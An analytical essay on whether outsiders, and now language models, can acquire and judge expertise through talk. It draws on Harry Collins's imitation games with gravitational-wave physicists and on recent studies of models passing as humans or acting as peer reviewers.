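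The rules helped him too. The organisers banned mathematical questions, and nobody asked personal ones, such as who had supervised a player's doctorate. The organisers also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, so the judges had to concentrate on the technical substance. Most of this seems fair. A physicist could expose any sociologist by asking about graduate school, but that wouldn't test how well the sociologist understood detectors.

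The ban on mathematics is harder to defend. Collins argued in a separate paper, summarised by Cardiff University, that mathematics is essential to physics but that not every physicist needs to be an accomplished mathematician. He read a passage of physics twice, working through the equations only the second time, and he asked physicists how much mathematics they had used when they last read a paper. But a physicist who skips the equations in most papers may still be able to check them when something looks wrong. A game without mathematics can't show whether Collins would have noticed an error that only a calculation reveals.

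### How much a pass proves

The sizes of the early experiments are a problem for more than Collins's own game. *The Imitation Game* (2016), Cardiff University's description of a project that ran from 2011 to 2016, reports that the team planned many more games in Cardiff to find out how many players they needed for an identification ratio that would change little if the games were repeated. The earlier ratios may therefore have been unstable. Arsal and colleagues add that the same people sometimes played several roles in the blind experiments, but the analysis treated their results as independent. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

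Whether someone passes also depends on how good the judge is. In *The imitation game*, Reisz (2017) recalls judging a game for Collins and Evans, questioning a man and a woman pretending to be a man, and confidently taking the woman for the man. Evans and colleagues tested whether judges would do better with help. They ran 84 games about gender, 36 with teams in each role and 48 with individuals. Both men and women found it harder to pass when teams wrote the questions and the genuine answers. So some pretenders who fooled a single judge might have failed against teams, even though they knew just as much.

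When a group passes, immersion may not be the reason. The researchers later played about 200 games in each of several countries, treating a high pass rate as a sign that one group understands another. Collins reports that in South Africa white people understood black people much better than the reverse, although others had argued that the opposite was true in the United States. He suggests that changing power relations might explain this. That is possible, but an explanation found after the result supports the theory less than a successful prediction does, such as the one about perfect pitch.

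Most of the results also describe groups, and as Collins and Evans point out, we can't infer from a high pass rate among blind players what any one of them can do. The physicists' game does test an individual, which is one reason it has attracted so much attention, but it has the smallest sample.

Written answers also don't test practical skill. A person could describe perfectly how to align a mirror and be hopeless at doing it. Under the theory, an immersed outsider need not have practical skill, so this is no objection to it. But it would matter if some judgements, such as noticing by feel that an instrument is badly adjusted, depended on practical skill in a way that a few questions did not reveal.

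### Answering is not assessing

In an imitation game, only the judge has to assess anyone's work. The pretender has to answer questions, and answering well can take judgement, especially when a question asks for reasons. The physicists acting as judges would probably have noticed a serious technical blunder, but they had to decide who was the physicist, not whose answers were correct. If most gravitational-wave physicists shared a mistaken belief, a pretender would be more likely to pass by repeating it than by correcting it.

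A defender of premise 2, that learning from talk yields only more talk, can accept all these results, since pretenders pass by talking like experts in the field. Collins and Evans expect a language test to expose bad technical verdicts too, but it can do so only if pretenders must give verdicts on cases where they haven't already heard what the experts think.

Arsal and colleagues asked one group of outsiders, mobility specialists with an average of 13 years' experience of working with blind people, to tell genuine blind accounts from imitations. They expected the specialists to do this better than other sighted people. The specialists scored higher (0.678 against 0.441), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). The researchers had not measured how deeply the specialists were involved in blind people's lives, so the result doesn't settle whether immersion improves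 an outsider's judgement.

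## Can an immersed outsider mark answers as an expert does?

In 2015, ten years after nine physicists had failed to pick him out, Collins set up a second game in which he marked answers as well as writing them. For several years he had gone to only about one gravitational-wave meeting a year, and he wanted to see whether the game would show how far his expertise had faded. He thinks recognising a right answer is nearly as good a sign of understanding as giving one.

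A physics professor at Cardiff wrote eight questions. One asked how a detector's sensitivity would change at different frequencies if its laser were ten times as powerful. Another asked whether a single detector could work out the direction and distance of a continuous source of gravitational waves. Nine people answered: three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew Collins's work on the field, and Collins himself. He shuffled the 72 answers individually, so a marker couldn't follow one person through the list.

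Markers gave each answer 4 points ("knows GW physics"), 3 ("understands"), 2 ("unconvincing") or 1 ("does not know GW physics"), so a set of eight answers could score from 8 to 32. The table gives the average totals. The last row is the specialists' total minus the other physicists', which shows how far apart each group of markers placed them.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 different gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
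|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| Specialists minus other physicists | 8 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

The social scientists who didn't know Collins's work gave everyone between 17 and 20, so they barely distinguished specialists from sociologists. Those who did know it separated the groups half as much as the specialists did. Collins separated them slightly more than the specialists did, but that doesn't make him a better judge. He marked severely, giving the other physicists 13 where the specialists gave them 19, and nothing in the game shows that 13 was fairer. But he and the specialists did prefer the same people's answers, even though the answers were anonymous.

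The other three physicists did surprisingly badly. The specialists' marks for them averaged 2.4 per answer, only a little better than "unconvincing" and not much above the social scientists' 2.1. The best of the three told Collins about relying on seminars, semi-popular articles, and papers read for peer-review and policy committees. This is awkward for Collins and Evans, who offer referees and committee members as examples of people with interactional expertise. If this physicist is typical, some people sit on such committees with a much weaker grasp of the field than Collins had.

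### How much can one marker show?

Collins later asked two more physicists to mark the answers. They worked on theoretical optical physics and particle physics at a university where gravitational waves were not a central concern. The first gave the specialists 19, the other physicists 18, the social scientists 19 and Collins 17, which is close to random. The second gave the same groups 25, 18 and 18, and Collins 19.

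Collins averages the two sets of marks and concludes that these physicists discriminated about as poorly as the social scientists who didn't know his work. The average is misleading, because one of the two physicists separated the specialists from the other physicists by 7 points, nearly as much as the specialists did. That marker was also the only one to put Collins far below the specialists. Collins finds this puzzling and suggests that style may have played a role. If so, style may also have helped the same marker recognise the specialists, and we can't rule out that it helped Collins.

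The difference between these two physicists also shows how much a result can depend on who does the marking. Collins was the only immersed outsider in the game, and he organised it, wrote the report and marked his own answers. He gave himself 28 where the specialists gave him 25, although he marked the answers four months after writing them and recognised only two as his. His higher mark for himself doesn't affect the gap of 10, which comes from other people's answers. But that gap is calculated from averages, and a marker could match the specialists' averages fairly well while disagreeing with them about many individual answers.

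### An answer ten years out of date

Collins looked closely at one question on which he and the specialists disagreed. The Einstein Telescope, a possible future detector, would be underground and use very cold components, and the question was which sources of noise these two features would reduce. Collins thought his own answer was the correct one.

He was thinking of gravity gradients, which are changes in the gravitational pull on a detector's mirrors. He believed they came mostly from changes in air density as the wind blew, and that putting the detector at a shallow depth would reduce them. This had been the accepted view a decade earlier, when he was more deeply involved in the field. Physicists had since found that the wind had little effect and that the serious problem was the pull of tiny ripples in the ground, which come from seismic noise. A detector would have to be much deeper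 to escape those, and few physicists were considering that because they had other ways to compensate.

Collins had a coherent reason for his verdict, but he was wrong about which of two real effects is larger. Settling that takes measurement or calculation, and Collins could do neither. He had learned the answer from people who could, at a time when they gave a different answer. However well he followed their reasoning, his verdict could only be as current as what they had told him.

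He calls the mistake an iconic example of interactional expertise beginning to degrade, and says this is bound to happen to anyone who isn't continually mixing with the community. In their joint paper, Collins and Evans say more cautiously that this idea still needs testing.

The mistake is weaker evidence for the need for conversation than it seems. Collins quotes a review from 2000 that attributes gravity gradients to tides and weather, and another from 2011 that identifies seismic surface waves as the dominant source. So the correction had been in print for about four years when he marked the answers. A diligent reader could have found it, but would have needed to know to trust the later review. Collins thinks a short conversation would have brought him up to date on such technical matters.

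### Whom to take seriously

Collins also felt that he was losing domain-specific discrimination, the specialists' knowledge of whom and what to take seriously. He found this loss much harder to repair, since such knowledge takes years to acquire. When the first detection of gravitational waves came in September 2015, he saved 104 emails from the physicists' discussions over the first two days. They came from 45 people, and he knew only about 20 of them. He thinks he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. Without knowing who the senders were and why they were writing, he couldn't tell how seriously to take much of what they wrote.

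Collins told one of the scientists that he found a certain argument very weird. The scientist agreed, but added that it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. Collins didn't know the person and couldn't appreciate the remark, but he had still spotted the argument's weakness, or at least had the same reaction as a specialist. Similarly, in the marking game, he still separated specialists' unsigned answers from other physicists' answers even though he was losing his knowledge of the people in the field. Collins treats domain-specific discrimination as a component of technical expertise, but here he could do a good deal of judging without it.

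His standard example of the skill is Weber's 1996 paper, which specialists dismissed without reading. In 2015 Collins and his colleagues found that it passed the automated screening of arXiv, the website where physicists post papers, usually before a journal publishes them. Reyes-Galindo (2016) describes how the screening works in *Automating the Horae*. One program uses technical terms, such as "black hole" or "superconductivity", to identify a paper's subject. Another measures how often the paper uses the most common words, a pattern that reflects the writer's training whatever the subject. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, wanted only to sort papers by subject. To his surprise, the software also picked out the work of cranks, because people without a physicist's training don't write as physicists do.

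This automates the test of sounding like an insider, and Weber, who had been publishing physics for decades, passed it. Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo (2016) put four papers through the filters and concluded in *A note concerning primary source knowledge* that even filters that are good at catching fringe topics cannot fully acquire domain-specific discrimination. This is unsurprising, since counting the words in a paper doesn't show what physicists have come to think of its author. arXiv's human moderators told Reyes-Galindo that even they read very few papers in full and go by clues such as familiar names, standard topics and suitable references.

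### Judging arguments or judging people?

Collins and Weinel define domain-specific discrimination as a "non-technical" expertise that technical experts use "to judge their fellow experts", which makes it a skill in judging people. But an opinion of a person can rest on earlier judgements of their arguments, as it did in Weber's case. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, recounts that six other experiments failed to find the waves that Weber claimed to have detected. His critics exchanged data and computer programs to check one another, and still found nothing when they analysed their own data by his preferred method. Weber had also admitted to a programming error that created spurious matches between his two detectors, and had reported matches between recordings made four hours apart. By 1975 almost no physicist believed him. Those who didn't read his 1996 paper were relying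 on a judgement that others had made about twenty years earlier by assessing his work on its merits.

People who rely on an old verdict may not notice a new argument. Critics had accused Weber of adjusting his threshold for counting something as a signal until he got the best result. In 1976 he and his collaborators published data meant to show that the signal appeared whatever threshold they used. Franklin found that nobody tried to answer this defence, and he concludes that Weber had lost all credibility on gravitational waves.

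Physicists did not dismiss everything Weber wrote, though. In 1984 he claimed that a sapphire crystal small enough to hold in one hand could detect neutrinos, particles so hard to detect that other physicists were looking for them with a tank of 100,000 gallons of cleaning fluid. The physicists who responded knew the claim was Weber's, and they answered it with arguments and measurements. As Franklin describes, several published objections to the calculation. Two of them pointed out that if Weber's reasoning were right, X-rays should pass through crystalline silicon quite differently from silicon without a crystal structure, and they don't. Two other physicists, Franson and Jacobs, built an experiment sensitive enough to show the effect in a single run, and saw no sign of it in 22 runs.

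Specialists didn't completely ignore the 1996 paper either. Tricarico, Ortolan and colleagues (2001), in *Correlation between gamma-ray bursts and gravitational waves*, cite it as previous work on the link Weber had claimed. They compared the times of 120 gamma-ray bursts with the output of AURIGA, a detector in Italy, and found two coincidences, when they would have expected about two and a half by chance. Whatever they thought of Weber, they tested the kind of connection he had reported, though a citation doesn't prove that anyone read the paper closely.

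An author's name can also affect the verdict on a paper that the judge does read. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 3,299 potential reviewers of a finance manuscript to five conditions, which differed in the author information shown. The manuscript was by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known young researcher. Among those who reviewed it, 23% recommended rejection when they saw only Smith's name, 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only Inoua's.

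The paper was the same each time, so its merits can't explain the difference. A reviewer may reasonably use an author's record to guess at things a paper can't show, such as how carefully the author collected the data, but this is very unlikely to account for a gap of 42 percentage points. As a group, these reviewers did badly on the test of responding to merits rather than surface. However, they were reacting to fame, which is much less informative than a specialist's knowledge of a colleague's past mistakes.

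Domain-specific discrimination is therefore most useful when a reader has to take something on trust, as with most reports of experiments, or has too many papers to read. It is much less useful when the whole argument is on the page, as in the Aunt Dahlia case, where someone who lacked it could still have seen why the objection to premise 1 fails.

### Does a judge need to be able to do the thing?

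Collins marked answers about work he could not do. He and Evans call a similar ability in critics and other judges technical connoisseurship. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a set of reading notes on their book, quotes their description of it as "experience within the conventions of judgment" rather than experience of the skill.

Gymnastics allows a more direct comparison, because some judges can perform the skill they are judging and others can't. In one study, 58 judges watched videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. The judges who could do it on the beam gave better ratings than those who couldn't. But when 35 judges rated 21 gymnasts on the vault, those who could perform the skill rated no better than those who couldn't. Judges with a higher licence did better than those with a lower one. The judges who could perform the vault did look at the gymnasts in much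 the same way as the highly licensed judges, except that they paid more attention to the feet.

So practical ability may help people judge some skills, but it doesn't seem to be a general requirement. Even the balance-beam result could have another explanation. The researchers compared judges who already had the skill with judges who didn't, and the first group may also have spent longer in the sport or trained under better coaches.

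These results count against the view that people can't judge what they can't do. They give less support to the idea that being able to talk about a skill is enough to judge it, because nobody in these experiments had to judge a handspring after only hearing or reading about it. A gymnastics judge who has never done a handspring has still watched many.

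## Have language models passed as experts?

Researchers have also run imitation games in which the pretender is a language model. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reports an early one with specialist judges. The researchers took GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, and trained it further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the model, and collected four of the model's answers to each question without picking out the best. Judges then saw all five answers and tried to find Dennett's, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

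The researchers expected 25 experts on Dennett's work to pick his answer about 80% of the time, but the experts picked it only 51% of the time. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise his answer, they recognised it about 39% of the time (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.20 ≈ 0.51). On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs were right 48% of the time, while people with no special background did little better than chance.

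GPT-3 didn't pass, since the experts did far better than guessing. It is now a very old model, and the judges could not question it, so we can learn little from the experiment about what models can do today. But the experiment does show how much a result depends on the judges. Experts could tell GPT-3's answers from a philosopher's about half the time, while ordinary people could hardly tell them apart.

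### Passing as a person

The best-known recent results come from ordinary judges. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. The judges were undergraduates and paid online participants, who played 1,023 five-minute games. Additional online participants later played 396 fifteen-minute games. The table shows how often judges took the machine for the human; random guessing would give 50%.

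| Machine | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with a persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% | not tested |

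The persona instructions told GPT-4.5 to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The judges then judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they did the actual humans. They usually recognized ELIZA as a machine, so they were not simply guessing.

This pass is convincing but has little to do with expertise. Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from noticing that one player didn't know something an AI would know. A physicist who answered every technical question correctly might therefore have looked like the machine. Ignorance helped a player seem human here, though it would have exposed Collins in his game with the gravitational-wave physicists. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence, and leave games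 with expert judges to future research.

Ordinary judges also miss mistakes that only an expert would recognise. If a model had wrongly told one of these undergraduates that LIGO's prototype used power recycling, the undergraduate would have had no reason to object.

### Passing as a climber or a Finn

*Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025) reports a pilot study in which rock climbers acted as judges and could ask anything they thought would distinguish ChatGPT-4 from a fellow climber. The model passed in several areas of climbing talk but failed on bodily experience. It got the slang and the facts right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing.

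That seems to support Dreyfus and Selinger, who thought full understanding needs a body. It may not hold for later models, though. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to catch a machine. They point out that the training data contain a lot of writing about things like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

Segersven's later study with Henttonen, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), tested whether GPT-5.2 could pass as Finnish. Thirty-six people in Finland questioned the model and another participant, in Finnish, for at least three rounds. The researchers expected the judges to identify the model, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish is very different from formal Finnish. The model wrote its own role instructions, so the researchers' ideas about how to seem Finnish could not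 help it. But they told it roughly how long the human's answer was, which removed length as a clue.

In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The identification ratio was (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or about 0.03, where 0 is chance. (Segersven and Henttonen treat only guesses at the lowest confidence level as undecided, while Collins and Evans discard the lowest two.) With so few games, the margin of error runs from about −0.3 to 0.36, so Finns in general may have some ability to spot the model, even though this sample didn't show it. The experiment also didn't include a weak pretender, such as ELIZA, so it didn't test whether these judges could catch an easier target.

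The model passed partly because of what it had learned about Finland and partly because the judges had not realised that a model could write casual Finnish. In 23 round-by-round verdicts, the judges cited colloquial language as a sign that the writer was human. They were right in 2 of these, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. The way people write has consistently been the best clue in games with human pretenders, but it misled the judges here.

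In *Confidence without consensus?*, scientists reviewing urology abstracts could not reliably distinguish AI-written ones from human ones, and they rated Claude's abstracts as nearly as human as those written by people. The reviewers' confidence did not predict whether they were right. But an abstract summarises a study, and someone can write a normal-sounding one without assessing anything.

### Moral reasoning and advice

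Other experiments asked people to rate answers, sometimes in addition to guessing who wrote them. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) gave 299 American raters ten pairs of answers about whether and why an action was wrong. A person wrote one answer in each pair and GPT-4 wrote the other. Before they knew that a computer had written any of the answers, the raters scored GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including intelligence and trustworthiness. When then asked which answers came from the computer, they did better than chance.

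GPT-4 thus failed to pass as human even though its answers were rated higher, and their apparent quality may have given it away. The researchers had not asked it to imitate anyone. The result led to headlines such as Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, but the humans were university undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's advantage to its style.

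*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". In the study, 900 people recruited online rated advice on 50 dilemmas. On average, they found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, nuance was the only quality on which the two did not differ significantly.

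The Decoder's headline goes further than the experiment, which measured *perceived* expertise. When Collins asked social scientists who didn't know his work to mark answers about gravitational waves, they could hardly tell specialists from sociologists. Ordinary people probably judge moral advice better than they judge detector physics, since they give and receive advice all their lives. But nobody checked whether the raters in the GPT-4o experiment could tell a good argument from a weak one that was equally well written. A warm, careful style could by itself suggest three of the four qualities on which GPT-4o won.

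### Reviewing scientific papers

Peer review is a better test case, because a review is evaluative discourse and specialists can judge it. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) reports that in 2023, ten people gave GPT-4's reviews the same average helpfulness score as human reviews. Researchers have since run much larger trials.

The largest took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest difference was 0.67 points, on a scale from −2 to 2, for identifying technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain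 technical errors themselves.

The organisers had labelled every AI review, so the comparison wasn't blind. The AI reviews also contained no score or recommendation, which gave disappointed authors less reason to resent them. Authors did favour the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then how significant it was, then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

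| | Best human reviewer | Worst human reviewer | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.3% | 79.1% | 86.2% |
| Significance of correct criticisms (0 to 2) | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.61 |
| Enough evidence, if correct and at least marginally significant | 92.2% | 89.7% | 97.1% |
| Correct, highly significant and well evidenced | 48.2% | 36.2% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often than the best human's, but a larger share of them met all three standards. Some of that lead may come from Kim and colleagues limiting each model to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine and sometimes included small points such as typos. Including minor points can lower a human's share even if their five best criticisms are better than the model's. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2 at least as good as the best human 48.6% of the time.

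The scientists probably knew which reviews came from models, since they had to say how each AI reviewer compared with the humans. The models' criticisms also had a distinctive layout of claims and supporting quotations. Many of the models' errors came from a limited grasp of the methodological conventions of particular subfields. Collins and Evans would expect this, because they think people learn such conventions by talking with specialists.

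A cardiology study disguised the reviews more thoroughly. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) took 40 manuscripts that a journal had already handled, along with their 77 human reviews, and generated 41 reviews with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two investigators rewrote all 118 reviews in one template, removing bullet points, stock openings and other signs of AI writing. Two experienced editors then scored them without knowing where they came from. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4.

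The researchers used only two editors and didn't measure how well the two agreed. Some of the seven criteria, such as politeness and a clear conclusion, also have little to do with whether a criticism is right. But precision, which includes accuracy, had one of the largest gaps (1.90 against 1.44 out of 2).

The models' recommendations were also close to those of the human reviewers. A model and a human agreed on whether to reject a manuscript 87% of the time, compared with 80% for two humans. Neither the models nor the humans were very good at predicting the journal's decision. The models matched it on 27 of 40 manuscripts, and the majority of human reviewers matched it on 23 of the 32 manuscripts that had a majority. The models may have had an advantage, because they could search the web and all 40 manuscripts were eventually published.

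Earlier models could write reviews without sharing reviewers' standards. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* (Moshirfar, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers rejected 73% of 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals, while ChatGPT-4o and Gemini each rejected 2%. Any one of the models' reviews might have seemed normal to an author, but an editor who relied on their recommendations would have accepted almost everything.

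### What passing establishes

Models now pass the first of the four tests, sounding like an evaluator, at least in written peer review. The cardiology study is the best evidence, because the editors knew what a good review looks like and did not know which reviews a model had written. But nobody asked them to guess who had written each one. They might have recognised some of the AI reviews and still rated them highly, as Aharoni and colleagues' raters did with GPT-4's moral reasoning.

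Some of these results show more than an ability to sound right, because specialists checked the criticisms against the papers and found them correct. But a reviewer chooses what to criticise and can say nothing about the hardest parts of a paper, whereas someone marking a fixed set of answers has to judge every one.

Nobody appears to have put a model through the marking version of the imitation game, in which Collins marked 72 anonymous answers alongside gravitational-wave physicists. It would not be difficult to run:

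1. A specialist writes technical questions that have no published answers, including some that a calculation or measurement can settle.
2. Specialists, scientists from neighbouring fields and outsiders answer them. An editor evens out the length and style, then shuffles the answers individually.
3. Several models mark every answer, as do a second group of specialists, some immersed outsiders and some people who don't know the field.
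4. The researchers compare the marks answer by answer, to see whether each model agrees with the specialists as closely as they agree with each other.

The comparison in step 4 would avoid a weakness of Collins's game, where similar averages could have hidden disagreements about individual answers. Using several immersed outsiders would also show whether his result was typical. Reusing his 72 answers would be easier, but a model may have learned from his published account of them.

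The organisers could also plant a correct answer in clumsy prose, a wrong one in confident jargon, and one that repeats Collins's mistake about gravity gradients, a view physicists held until they corrected it. A model that had only learned how specialists talk might give high marks to the jargon, or to the outdated answer if most of what it had read was older than the correction.

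## Why do sociologists of expertise say language models are different?

Collins's years among the physicists are the best evidence that a person can learn to judge a field's arguments by talking with its members. He thinks language models can't do the same because they read the internet instead of growing up in a society. Their lack of bodies isn't his objection, since he writes in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) that language can to a large extent replace practice. He also writes there that current models come closer to human socialisation than any earlier kind of AI.

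### Growing up on the internet

Collins divides human socialisation into three stages. Small children learn to speak and pick up basic moral ideas from their families. Schools teach them to write and introduce more technical ideas. Universities, apprenticeships and jobs then teach them the language and skills of a speciality. A language model starts partway through the second stage, with written text.

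Collins thinks the first stage works because it is so narrow. He speculates that a child learns that the world is stable, and that statements about it can be true, because a parent calls a rattle a rattle every time. He sees something similar at the frontier of research, where a small, selective group of scientists who know and trust each other agree on how to describe things that are new to everyone. The internet doesn't restrict who takes part in this way, so a fringe opinion there can look much like one that nearly everybody accepts.

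Almost everyone who writes in English online writes it fluently, so a model trained on their writing becomes fluent too. But these writers don't agree about what is true, so Collins thinks the same training gives the model no reliable knowledge. This would explain how a model could be fluent without being competent. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books he had supposedly written. Two were other people's books with altered titles, and he could find no trace of a third.

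Collins imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and has access to the whole internet but has no family. Collins thinks this child would form no stable picture of the world despite being conscious, so his argument doesn't depend on whether models are conscious.

The weak point in this argument is the idea that a model mixes together all the opinions in its training data. A physics journal and a crank's website would continue the same sentence differently, and a model has to pick up the difference to predict both well. Learning that difference doesn't settle which source is right, but developers then use human feedback to favour some kinds of answer over others. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation, with programmers acting as surrogate parents. He objects that it isn't foolproof and gives the company's owners a great deal of power. Both objections are reasonable, but they don't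 show that a model trained this way can't tell good sources from bad. When Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, every model answered no, although many people online say they do.

In June 2026 Collins, Thorne, Evans and Paul Newbury published a classification of 13 kinds of failure in language models, which they trace mainly to where the models get their information. Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) describes two of its ideas. People acquire a "classroom sensibility", a sense of when evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty, whereas models have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis.

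The classification illustrates each failure with an example, which can show that the failure happens but not how often, or that a lack of schooling caused it. Training that rewards guessing more than admitting ignorance could produce the same tendency, and developers could change that training without giving the model any schooling.

### From conversation to print

Collins and Thorne apply the argument to science. In their account, a new idea starts in conversation within a small group, and most go no further. The rest gradually reach preprints, journals and finally settled knowledge. Email counts as conversation if the people writing already know each other in person.

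One of their examples is the TEA laser, a kind of carbon dioxide laser. Scientists who built one from a circuit diagram would naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser wouldn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group were likely to mount the capacitor as the group did, upside down in a frame above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which lowered its inductance (the tendency of a wire to oppose changes in current). Most people understood the reason only later, and until they wrote it down, someone who knew only the written instructions would probably have built a laser that failed.

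Language models learn only from what people have written down. Collins and Thorne conclude that models "seem to be getting cleverer only because humans are getting cleverer". People write down the solution to a problem, or developers insert it "by hand", and the next model gets the problem right.

Elsewhere in the same article they claim only to have identified "a class of apparent improvements" that depends on what people have written. This weaker claim is very likely true, since some improvements must come from new text. But it gives little support to premise 2, that learning from talk yields only more talk. That premise needs something closer to the stronger claim.

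### Ten physicists and a fringe paper

Their evidence about how scientists judge new claims comes from a survey that Collins described in a working paper, *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, and published in 2014 as *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science*. In late 2010, a physicist at an established university, whom Collins calls John Clapham in the working paper, sent him a paper from the journal *Progress in Physics*. Clapham argued that LIGO and similar detectors could never work because their light travels through a vacuum. He thought gravitational waves would have a visible effect only if the light passed through a dielectric, an electrically insulating material such as glass.

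Collins emailed the paper to a dozen scientists in the field and asked them to treat it as if a colleague had sent it. Ten replied, and none intended to study it further. Eight had never heard of the journal and nine had never heard of the author. One physicist in the field admitted that the paper was "professionally done" and that Clapham "knows how to write a scientific paper".

Collins put together eight reasons for ignoring it. The first is his own, from his understanding of how scientists learn what to read, and the others come from the replies:

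1. The physicists' training had directed their attention elsewhere.
2. The style seemed wrong in ways that are hard to spell out.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this paper or similar ones by him.
6. He had little record of scientific accomplishment.
7. The paper and the journal drew on a small circle of authors who cited themselves and each other.
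8. It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, and such attacks were past their sell-by date.

Collins and Thorne count almost all of these judgements as tacit knowledge. You can learn something from not having heard of a journal only if you know which journals you ought to have heard of. An experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw "no obvious red flags", which suggests that a general training in physics isn't enough.

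But the ten physicists also relied on written information. Some looked up the author or the journal on the web, and one noticed that the same few people kept appearing as authors and that editors often acted as referees. The journal had also published a declaration complaining of "deplorable censorship" by mainstream editors. arXiv had put Clapham's 40 most recent papers in its general physics section, which physicists take less seriously than the others. An outsider who knew what to look for could have found all this. Collins accepts that insiders could explain their criteria to outsiders, and his list partly does this. A machine could partly use even the second reason, since arXiv's software already picks out cranks by their use of common words.

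Some of the physicists' reasons for dismissing the paper concerned its argument. Collins counts only one physicist, a theorist who had done related calculations years earlier, as dismissing it on purely technical grounds. But others objected that Clapham ignored experiments showing that light travels at the same speed in every direction, or that his effect would have shown up in other experiments. These are objections on the merits that a reader could learn from print, but "past its sell-by date" makes them sound like a matter of fashion.

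The survey also compares the physicists only with Collins. Collins and Thorne don't report giving the paper to a model, so they have no direct evidence that a model would have taken it more seriously than the physicists did. A good test would need more than one paper, because the skill they describe includes considering odd but promising ideas. Collins and Thorne object that a statistical measure of relevance would rule out radical innovation from the start. Reasons 3 to 6 would rule out an unknown innovator just as quickly, and one respondent acknowledged the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein".

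### The game show after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne draw their evidence about models from the Monty Hall problem. A game-show host hides a car in one of three boxes and a goat in each of the other two. A contestant chooses box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to box B. Box A still has its original 1/3 chance of containing the car, so box B has a 2/3 chance and the contestant should switch.

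In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors, through which the contestant could see the car. ChatGPT still recommended switching. About a year later, models were getting this right. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or developers had added a correction. Collins then tried a version in which the doors were opaque but the goats had defecated on the way into their boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. He and Thorne write that how it did so "remains a puzzle". The result is puzzling mainly if we accept their explanation, because it's unlikely that anyone had written about this version before.

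They invented another version in April 2025, in which a few survivors of an apocalypse play the Monty Hall game. The contestant picks box A, the host reveals a goat in box C, and the question is whether the contestant should switch. All 20 models they tried recommended switching, and none suggested that a goat might now be worth more than a car. All ten human answers they kept did. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A, which has a 2/3 chance of containing one.

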